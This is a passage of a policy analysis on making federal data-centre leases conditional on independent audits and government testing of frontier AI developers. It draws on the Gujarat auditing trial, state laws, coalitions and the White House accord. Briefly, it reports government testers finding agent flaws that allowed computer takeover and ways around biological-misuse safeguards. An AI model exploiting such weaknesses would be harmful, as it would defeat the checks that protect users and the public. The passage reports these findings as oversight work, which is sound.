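A leasing agency could therefore require an AAL-1 audit before it signs, and the lease could require an AAL-2 audit before the tenant trains or runs frontier models at the site. Building a data centre usually takes more than a year, which gives the parties time to find an auditor and agree on access. At $1 million a year, AAL-2 audits would cost $25 million over a 25-year lease. That is 5% of the $500 million threshold that is one way for a project to qualify for help under Trump's permitting order. AAL-3 belongs in the lease only as an option that the agency can take up later, because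 companies can't buy such an audit today.

The part of the audit that covers ordinary computer security could start at AAL-2 now, because most large companies already use penetration testers and security assessors. Fewer of these specialists know how to judge defences specific to model weights.

### Who audits frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had 15 to 20. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Irregular works on security. Big accounting firms have far more people and long experience of confidential work, but they would need to hire or subcontract AI specialists.

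A rough calculation suggests that the current workforce is large enough for a leasing programme. If an AAL-2 audit takes ten people six months, auditing six developers would take 30 person-years annually, perhaps a tenth of that workforce. But the same people are also needed for other work. For example, the EU code of practice asks signatories to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

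Evaluators' access to models varies widely. Most type questions into a model and read the answers. They rarely get more than a few weeks before a release, and sometimes only days. Companies have allowed too few queries for thorough testing, and have updated models halfway through a test, which invalidated the earlier results. By the end of 2025, the evaluators with the most access had also received versions of a model without its usual refusals, a view of its written reasoning, some internal documents and, as far as Brundage's team knew, a single staff interview.

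Evaluators also often lack the right to publish. They work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what is published. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, so even unpaid evaluators are under pressure to soften bad findings. In December 2025 several evaluation groups, including METR, set up the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what access they had and what limits the company placed on publication. It also says that payment must not depend on the result. An agency could make that standard a condition of a lease, and also require that the auditor be free to send the agency its findings without the tenant's approval.

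In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear plants and the largest banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could notice a relaxed filter on the day of the change, and could sit in on a release decision instead of reading the minutes a year later. Brundage's team lists embedded auditors as a low-tech way to work towards the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 needs.

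Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to see things their way. Regulators deal with this by rotating inspectors. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas a company that admits an evaluator voluntarily can presumably also ask that person to leave. A lease could let the agency approve the evaluator, bar the tenant from dismissing them without the agency's consent, and guarantee them a private channel to agency staff. The agency could easily check that an evaluator has a desk and a badge, but to learn whether the badge gives access to the right areas, it would have to ask the evaluator in private.

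### Audit duties in Illinois and California

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law that requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California instead passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the auditors.

| Law | What it does | Starts | What it leaves out |
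| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | A state body that picks the auditor |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Any duty to be audited |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before they sell certain AI audits | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Any duty to be audited |

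Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute's narrower requirement for an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Under that reading, the auditor might never check whether the company reported its incidents.

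The auditor must have relevant expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet written detailed auditing standards for frontier AI. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

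Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement a significant change from self-reported compliance. But the auditor can only check whether the developer follows the developer's own framework, and the developer chooses the auditor. A leasing agency could still save money by asking for the full Illinois report and paying the same auditor to answer a few questions the state doesn't ask.

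SB 813 is voluntary, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set the criteria for designating and suspending auditors. Grounds for suspension include false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity. Designated auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that the company had an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case on its own.

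AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits covered by the law to register from 2029. The state can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general, and members of the public can report misconduct. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The legislature weakened this safeguard, and the enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job during the audit, according to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could therefore still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired later.

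The Government Operations Agency told legislators that a 2025 version of the auditor registration scheme would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A federal agency with a few tenants would do better to use California's list of registered auditors than to build its own. It can't use the list before 2029, and both Californian laws define a covered audit in terms of state law. The lease should therefore explicitly require a registered auditor, even if state law would not.

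### The Gujarat trial

The Illinois law leaves the developer to hire and pay its auditor, as most audit systems do. This can make auditors reluctant to challenge their clients, especially when a few large clients provide most of their income. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts for years, but these are only two cases, and careless auditing can have other causes. The best experimental evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in India.

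The Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to undergo environmental audits since the 1990s. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) describes a two-year trial of a different system. Working with the regulator, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the others under the old one.

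Under the new system, the regulator's side assigned an auditor to each plant at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer controlled their income. Independent engineers repeated the readings at a random 20% of the places auditors had measured, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

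Independent engineers measured emissions at plants under the old system and found that about 59% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% did, and they tended to write down figures just below the limit. They passed 93 of every 100 plants, but at most 41 met the limit, so more than half of the plants that passed were breaking the law.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks together cut that by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Plants with the reformed auditors reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. That is a modest change for a typical plant, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment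 across the state.

Duflo and colleagues showed that the payment system affected both what auditors reported and what the plants did. Because the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

### How far the trial carries over to AI

The comparison with pollution audits works best for measurements that a second person can repeat. An engineer can return to the same chimney and get a similar reading if the first auditor was honest. Counting the copies of a model's weights, or checking whether two people approved each copy, is similar. But when two honest teams test a model for dangerous abilities, their results may differ because one team is better at drawing out what the model can do, so a gap between their results is weak evidence of cheating.

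Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so the regulator could assess auditors statistically. With five or six AI developers, one bad match between auditor and company would affect a large share of the industry. The plants cleaned up partly because the regulator could punish them, so an honest report to a leasing agency that won't act on it would probably change less.

Some AI auditors are non-profits with a reputation for independence and may be more honest than the consultants in Gujarat. But they depend on developers for access to the next model, and pooled fees alone would not remove that pressure. A lease can remove it by giving the auditor a right of access that the tenant can't withdraw after a bad report.

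### Assignment, fees and back-checks in a lease

An agency could copy the Gujarat system fairly closely. It would list qualified firms, remove those with a conflict of interest and pick one by lot, so that the developer can't choose a lenient auditor. Even if the list has only five firms and two are removed because they have worked for the developer, a lottery among the other three is better than letting the developer choose. The developer will worry about giving its secrets to a firm it didn't select, so it should be able to object for stated reasons, such as a firm's work for a rival.

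It is harder to decide how long an auditor should stay. A new team spends months learning how a company works, and AAL-3 assumes an engagement of several years. But auditors who stay for years grow sympathetic to the company and have more to lose if the relationship ends. A three-year term that the tenant can neither renew nor cut short seems a reasonable compromise for AAL-2.

Pooled fees are simpler for a landlord than for most regulators, since its tenants already pay it rent. Federal agencies often can't spend fees they collect without permission from Congress, so the lease could have each tenant pay a fixed sum into an account held by a bank, which would pay the auditor when the agency tells it to. The fee should be enough for a proper audit and shouldn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers, which lose money if an audit is wrong, but they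 don't recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence beyond trials like the one in Gujarat.

Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay under 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay. Pooling developers' fees solves part of this problem, because the auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing any one developer.

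Back-checks, in which a second team redoes some of an auditor's work, are probably the most useful part for an agency with few tenants, because it can sample findings within a single audit. If an auditor reports 50 findings, five of them wrong, a second team that redoes ten chosen at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one of the five. The first auditor should know that someone will check but not which findings. For model evaluations, the second team should have the first team's methods and the same access, so that a difference in skill doesn't look like dishonesty.

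Auditors also need oversight. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms and punish bad work. Brundage's team wants an equivalent for AI, with board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Until such a board exists, a leasing agency can record how often back-checks contradict each auditor and drop the worst from its list. It can also require the lead auditor to sign the report personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

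Agencies could use the same arrangements to give substance to the White House accord, whose signatories promised to use an outside auditor.

### Government testing as a condition

Government specialists can test for some dangers better than private auditors, because they know what hostile states can do and can handle classified information. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which provided for access to major new models before and after release and for joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The agreements gave the institute no power to block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with developers. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, considerably more than CAISI has.

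OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could, about half the time, take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testers from the British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways to get around its safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes had worked closely with OpenAI's engineers, and the British team had used versions of its systems that ordinary customers can't get.

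In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, apparently in response to their cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A developer can decline to take part, but a leasing agency could require its tenants to participate, just as Biden's order would have required tenants to join its research and testing memorandum.

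An official can check a signature in a minute, but the signature guarantees little, as with that memorandum. A developer could send the model two days before release and leave its usual filters on, blocking most of the testers' questions. A lease can prevent some of this by specifying things that the testing institute can record.

| What the lease could require | What the institute can record | What stays hard to judge |
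| --- | --- | --- |
| Access at least 30 days before release | The dates on which it received the model and the developer released it | Whether 30 days was enough |
| The model that customers will use | Matching fingerprints of the tested and released versions | Whether later changes matter |
| A version without safeguards | Whether it still refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests | Whether the developer shared its best techniques for drawing out abilities |
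| Internal test results | A list of what testers asked for and received | Results that nobody mentioned |
| A reply to each serious finding | The date and text of the reply | Whether the fix stops a slightly different attack |

The agency would then ask the institute for a short letter after each release, stating which of these the developer had provided. The letter would be hard to fake because the institute holds the evidence. But the institute relies on companies' goodwill for its other work, so it may hesitate to call one of them uncooperative. Sending the filled-in list, with dates, would be less awkward for its staff than giving an opinion.

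The lease should require the developer to give testers access and reply to their findings, but keeping the land should not depend on the test results, because a developer that could lose its site over a bad score would share as little as it could. If a finding were so serious that the government wanted to stop a release, it would need a law to do so, and that law would also apply to developers on private land.

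Government testing also concentrates power. A government that both leases the land and tests the developers could demand more tests from a company it dislikes or go easy on a favourite. Partly for this reason, Brundage's team prefers mostly private auditors under public oversight. A fixed list of duties in the lease limits what officials can demand, and an auditor chosen by lot can check that officials asked every tenant for the same things.

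## Rewarding practices or membership in a coalition

Checking the same duties at every tenant takes auditors, staff and years of work. An agency could avoid much of that work by giving land, power or licences to members of a coalition of developers that accept common safety commitments. The six signatories of the White House accord have been a possible coalition since September 2026. Alternatively, the agency could reward the practices themselves, so that any company with good enough evidence qualifies, whether or not it belongs to a coalition.

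A membership rule and a practice rule could look much alike in a lease. "The tenant shall remain a signatory of the accord" is a membership rule, and "the tenant shall have an approved outside auditor assess its controls every year" is a practice rule. But under the membership rule, the signatories can change the tenant's duties by changing the accord, and they may be able to decide who can become a tenant.

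### The case for membership

An official can confirm membership in a minute, without a security clearance or an engineer. But a signature shows only what a company promised when it signed. Supporters can answer that the coalition does the checking, and that a body run by AI companies will understand the evidence better than a land office. This answer holds only if the coalition examines its members and expels those that fail. Members have reasons to vote against expulsion, since a scandal at one company embarrasses them all and the next vote could be about them.

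A coalition can also update its standards quickly. When a test no longer distinguishes between models, engineers from the member companies could agree on a new one in weeks, while an agency would have to renegotiate its leases. But members can loosen a standard just as quickly. Several leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and a coalition would let them do this together and present it as a revision. An agency could hold developers to a fixed version of the standards, as it could with a single company's framework, but would then lose some of the speed.

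The best argument for requiring coalition membership is its effect on companies that stay out. Developers that retreated from pause pledges mostly cited rivals that might carry on. If the government gives land, power and chip licences only to members, outsiders have a reason to join, and each member can count on more of its competitors following the same rules. Rewarding specific practices also gives companies a reason to change, but it binds each company separately.

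The value of rewarding membership depends on what the coalition requires for entry. If joining takes only a signature, a developer that had stayed out can sign, get the land and carry on as before. The coalition can require real changes instead, but somebody then has to verify them, so the agency is still relying on a practice check, run by a body it doesn't control.

### The case for practices

If a government rewards practices, a tenant that stops guarding its model weights loses its claim to the site, even if it is still a member in good standing of every industry coalition. The drawbacks are that an agency can reward only the practices it can see, its checkers make mistakes, and companies will concentrate on whatever the checkers measure. But if a government rewards membership instead, either the coalition faces the same problems when it checks its members, or no one checks them.

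Rewarding practices lets companies outside a coalition qualify, including new companies and those that dislike some of the coalition's other policies. But a thorough audit may cost $1 million or more, whether the company has 50 employees or 5,000. Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, similarly argues that assurance smaller firms can't afford would leave gaps across the market (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An agency can reduce this problem by matching the depth of the audit to the danger. A company whose models are well behind the frontier needs a shorter audit than one whose latest model can break into a bank's computer systems.

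Incumbents also have no vote on who gets in, but they may still write the list of practices, because few others have the experience to do it. A badly chosen item can exclude small firms as effectively as a vote. RAND's benchmark for its fourth security level, for example, includes a security team of about 100 people. The agency can guard against this by publishing each requirement with the risk it addresses and letting a company show that it controls the same risk another way.

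### Competition law and public power

Competitors may lawfully agree on safety standards. Trouble starts when a government turns their standard into a gate and some of them control it.

The American electrical code shows how this can happen. A private fire-safety association writes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. In 1980 the association voted on whether to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in more kinds of building. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. They had followed the association's voting rules, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that governments' later adoption of the code did not by itself make the steel makers immune from antitrust law.

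Official encouragement doesn't protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to prop up petrol prices by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. An AI coalition would run the greatest risk if its members agreed to slow their training, because courts are very suspicious of agreements between rivals to produce less. Under the Defense Production Act, however, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence. Companies that stay within the terms have a defence against antitrust claims, and the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) monitor what they do.

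The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would be a sceptical monitor. He has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). *Incumbent Advantage*, on the commentary blog AI Central, makes the same charge against the White House accord. It argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, the six signatories would have written rules they already met, while smaller companies and developers that publish their weights would pay the full cost of compliance. The blog offers no evidence that the signatories intended this. However, one of them, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, does seem to have drafted the accord after pitching it at a state dinner, according to the reports in Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI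 accord*.

Giving public power to private companies also raises a constitutional concern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company does much of the administration, because the federal regulator kept the final decisions. The objection is weaker for a lease, which is a contract rather than a law, but an agency would still be wise to make the final decision itself.

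A government can also shut companies out by keeping its criteria private, since a company can't qualify under criteria it isn't allowed to read. In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies about the rules for frontier models and kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank generally opposed to Trump, calls the arrangement de facto licensing without authority from Congress.

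The choice of auditors can become political too. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), Bloomberg's account of the accord, reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review AI models because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement with some supporters who want to slow AI development. If an agency approves auditors, it should publish the qualifications it requires and give reasons when it refuses an auditor.

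### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has the best-studied coalition of this kind. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards, Canadian producers started Responsible Care, a set of commitments on safe management. The American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other subjects, and assessed their own progress. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

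*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that plants reported between 1987 and 1996 and adjusting for each plant's size and products. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. An official who rewarded membership in those years would have favoured companies that were making less progress. Plants estimate their own releases, so conscientious members may have found more to report, which could explain part of the gap.

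Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper they found that membership cut the chance of an accident by about 69%. The data in both studies end in 2001.

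The two findings may both be right. An explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while few people notice a slow leak of toxic chemicals, so companies have more reason to prevent explosions. If AI companies behave the same way, a coalition would do more to prevent a public break-in by an AI agent than to improve dangerous-capability tests that outsiders never see. A public agency would then be rewarding members for precautions they already had good reasons to take.

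In the mid-2000s the American association began requiring its members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. The data in the studies above end too early to show what this achieved. Evidence from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside certification, is encouraging. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that certified American plants cut their toxic emissions faster than uncertified ones. Both schemes mainly certify how a company manages risks rather than how much it pollutes, and the company chooses and pays the certifier, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

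Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They found signs that programmes without sanctions attract polluting companies, and that a credible threat of expulsion, as in the American forest industry's programme, can counter this.

### The customs partnership

The Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) is closer to what a leasing agency would need, because the government runs it. The US Customs Service started it in November 2001, when officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in a shipping container. Importers, carriers and other members describe how they protect their supply chains and commit to fixing weaknesses. In return, customs officers examine their cargo less often.

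Congress put the programme into law in 2006 and tied the size of the benefit to how much officials had verified. Once officials accept a company's paperwork, they can lower its risk score by up to a fifth of the threshold for high-risk cargo. The company gets larger benefits after officials visit and confirm that its measures are in place, and larger ones still if those measures exceed the minimum. Officials are supposed to make the first visit within a year where practicable, and to return at least every four years. They can suspend or expel members, and members can appeal.

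Before those rules, customs had been cutting inspections for members whose security it had not verified, and after three years it had validated only about a tenth of members, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2005. A long queue for validation was hard to avoid in a partnership that now has more than 11,000 members.

An agency can also lose track of the benefits it gives members. In 2017 the same office found C-TPAT's data too unreliable to show whether members' cargo moved faster than other cargo. A company has little reason to pay to stay in a programme if it can't tell what it gains.

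Customs calls C-TPAT participants members, but they don't vote on the security criteria or on who may join, and officials check their practices. Companies outside the program can still import goods, subject to ordinary inspection. An agency could do nearly everything that has worked in C-TPAT with a rule that rewards practices and doesn't require membership in a coalition.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

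Trump, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and the president of OpenAI signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced dates for some of the layers, according to CNA (2026). The last two columns of the table give an assessment of what an agency could do with each layer.

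| Layer | Dates set on 3 December | What an official could confirm | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended access to outside systems | An announced process by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | That a dated document exists | Whether it is demanding, and whether all six companies use the same one |
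| An internal team that checks the controls and the repair of problems | 31 December | The team's members and its reports | Whether it can hold up a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December | A signed contract | The auditor's skill, independence, access and freedom to publish |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | An "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | The directors' names and the minutes | What the committee must do about a bad finding |

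The December dates are an improvement, because an official can tell on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have nothing to audit against except what its client has written so far.

The accord also sets no qualifications or independence standards for external auditors and no duty to publish, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Desai adds that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope that leaves out the worst risks. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is clear from the accord's text.

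A former government negotiator, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, holds the accord to a stricter standard. The negotiator's team drew up agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investors to protect national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the negotiator would strike both words from a contract because nobody can prove a breach of them. The companies do commit firmly to meeting regularly on standards and best practices. A lease that required a tenant to "comply with the accord" would therefore oblige it to attend meetings and not much else.

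The loose wording has some justification, because the accord was a first step that six competitors could all sign and its text leaves room to turn the steps into law later. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of about ten people to watch over the enterprise. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, which may explain why they agreed so readily. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed.

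The list of signatories is also a poor guide to who should get public land. Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch where the leaders signed. Microsoft and Amazon were represented but didn't sign, although both build enormous data centres and train their own models. Nvidia signed, although it is mainly a chip supplier. It is unclear how another company could join, and no agency supervises the accord, so nobody is responsible for declaring that a signatory has broken it.

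### The Frontier Model Forum and the EU code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and security, funds research, and has arranged for members to share information about threats and flaws. Applicants have to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, and the Forum judges whether they do. It doesn't certify members' conduct or tell the public when one falls short. Its technical guidance could be useful to an agency, but membership mostly shows that the other members found a company acceptable.

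Any provider of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's code of practice. Most leading developers said they would when it appeared in summer 2025. The blogger thezvi reported in *The Week in AI Governance* that xAI accepted only the safety chapter and considered the others, especially the one on copyright, overreach, while Meta refused to sign.

| Company | White House accord, September 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | EU code's safety chapter, August 2025 |
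| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes |

Only three companies appear on all three lists. An agency that picked the accord would favour Meta over Microsoft, and one that picked the European code would do the reverse, though neither company's practices would have changed. As the xAI case shows, a coalition may also bundle the practice an agency wants with others that have nothing to do with safety. If the agency rewards the practice directly, it can require only that practice.

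Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces a company's work and uncertainty, but it is not a condition of selling a model in Europe, and it doesn't excuse a company that breaks the law. Every provider of a general-purpose model has the same legal duties. For signatories, the AI Office concentrates on whether they keep to the code. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

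### A worked example

Suppose 16 companies want public land, and six of them belong to a coalition. Four of the six members and three of the ten outsiders follow the practice the agency cares about. The agency can admit only the members, or it can check all 16 with a test that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not a company follows the practice. The figures for the check are averages, so they include fractions of a company.

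| Rule | Compliant companies admitted, of 7 | Non-compliant companies admitted, of 9 | Share of those admitted that comply | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members only | 4 | 2 | 67% | 0 |
| Practice check for everyone | 6.3 | 0.9 | 88% | 16 |
| Members only, each of which must also pass the check | 3.6 | 0.2 | 95% | 6 |

The membership rule excludes three of the seven companies that deserve a place and admits two that don't. The practice check makes fewer errors of both kinds but needs 16 examinations. Requiring both selects the most reliable companies but excludes every deserving company outside the coalition.

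A bad check can be worse than rewarding coalition membership without one. If the test wrongly failed 28% of compliant companies and wrongly passed 28% of the others, the share of compliant companies among those it passed would be no higher than among the coalition's members. With the lenient check in the earlier example, which passed 95% of compliant companies and 40% of the others, that share would be 65%, slightly lower than the coalition's. An agency that can't afford a decent check might reasonably reward membership in a good coalition instead, if one exists.

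The membership list is reliable only while joining brings no great reward. Once members get cheap land, outsiders will want to join. If all ten outsiders join and no company changes its conduct, seven of the 16 members (44%) will comply, and choosing from the list will be no better than choosing companies at random. At least four of the nine companies that fall short would have to reform for the list to be as informative as before. Responsible Care gives little reason to expect that when companies can join without a real check.

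### Membership as evidence that an agency can rebut

In a mixed design, the agency accepts membership as evidence that a company follows a practice unless other evidence contradicts it, and a company outside the coalition can prove in another way that it follows the practice. The European arrangement is similar, as is the system American hospitals have worked under for decades. A hospital must meet federal safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay it. It can show that it meets them with a certificate from an approved private body, the largest of which is the Joint Commission, or through an inspection by state officials.

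The hospital scheme tests its private inspections by having state inspectors revisit a sample of certified hospitals soon afterwards. In the mid-2010s, the state inspectors found serious problems that the private inspectors had missed at more than a third of the sampled hospitals. Some conditions may have changed between the visits, and the two teams may judge differently. Even so, the federal government could tell how far to trust the certificates only because it kept rechecking them.

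Suppose the agency admits all six coalition members among the 16 companies, then checks two of them at random and removes any that fail. It also checks all ten outsiders. On average it ends up with 6.6 compliant tenants and 2.1 others, so 76% comply. That is better than relying on membership alone but worse than checking everyone, and it saves only four checks. If each check costs $1 million, the agency saves $4 million but takes on an average of 1.2 more non-compliant tenants than if it had checked everyone. That is a poor bargain for sites worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Customs needs such shortcuts because it has thousands of members, but an agency with six or eight serious applicants can check them all.

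Coalition membership can still save a developer work. If the coalition requires a yearly audit that meets the agency's standard, a member can submit that report instead of getting another audit. A developer outside the coalition can commission the same audit from a qualified firm. Both then qualify on the evidence, and the member's only advantage is that it already has a report.

Before it relies on a coalition's evidence, an agency should ask for:

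- published entry criteria that any developer can meet, with reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the membership;
- assessment by people whom the assessed company can't dismiss for a bad finding;
- a record of suspensions and expulsions, and immediate notice to the agency of each new one;
- 60 days' notice before any standard changes, during which the agency can withdraw recognition.

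The White House accord meets none of these yet. Its signatories could change that at the regular meetings they have promised to hold, and the leasing agencies might encourage them by promising less paperwork.

The lease should also list the events that rebut the presumption, such as an auditor's reservation, an unreported incident, an employee's credible complaint or a failed spot check. The company would then have perhaps 30 days to produce the underlying records, and its membership would not count until it did. Without such a list, officials would have to argue over whether the evidence justified doubting a respected coalition, and many would avoid the argument.

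The agency also needs a deadline for answering developers outside the coalition. If a member gets an answer in a month and an outsider waits a year and a half, the outsider will probably build somewhere else. The agency should check both against the same written practices and offer them the same rent and lease length, because a discount for members would again reward membership rather than practices.

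## Binding the firm that trains the model

An agency can hold every applicant to the same written practices and still miss the company that trains the model, because a lease binds the company that signs it. Most of the companies now negotiating for federal land build, power or finance data centres. A frontier developer may rent its chips from a cloud company, which rents the building from an owner, which leases the land from the government. To make the developer guard its model weights or report incidents, the agency has to pass those requirements down through each contract or have the developer sign an agreement directly.

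### Who signs for the land

In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, chose the engineering and government-services contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The plan is for a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of generation beside it, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. NNSA (2026) named no AI developer that would use the campus and said its choice was not a final award.

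Other recent choices were similar.

| Site | Companies | Their business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Engineering and government services |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, NextEra Energy and three local power companies | Investment and electricity |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | Investment |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne, which funds managed by KKR and BlackRock own | Running data centres |

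The American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* lists the Paducah partners. The Army made its two conditional choices in March 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The leases would run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

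Under the Army's offer of November 2026, the landlord has a less direct link to the developer. The Army asks for power plants, with a data centre as an option, and won't consider a data centre alone. According to the National Law Review, winning bidders must find their own customers for the electricity and the computing. A bidder could therefore sign a 25-year lease before anybody knows who will train models there.

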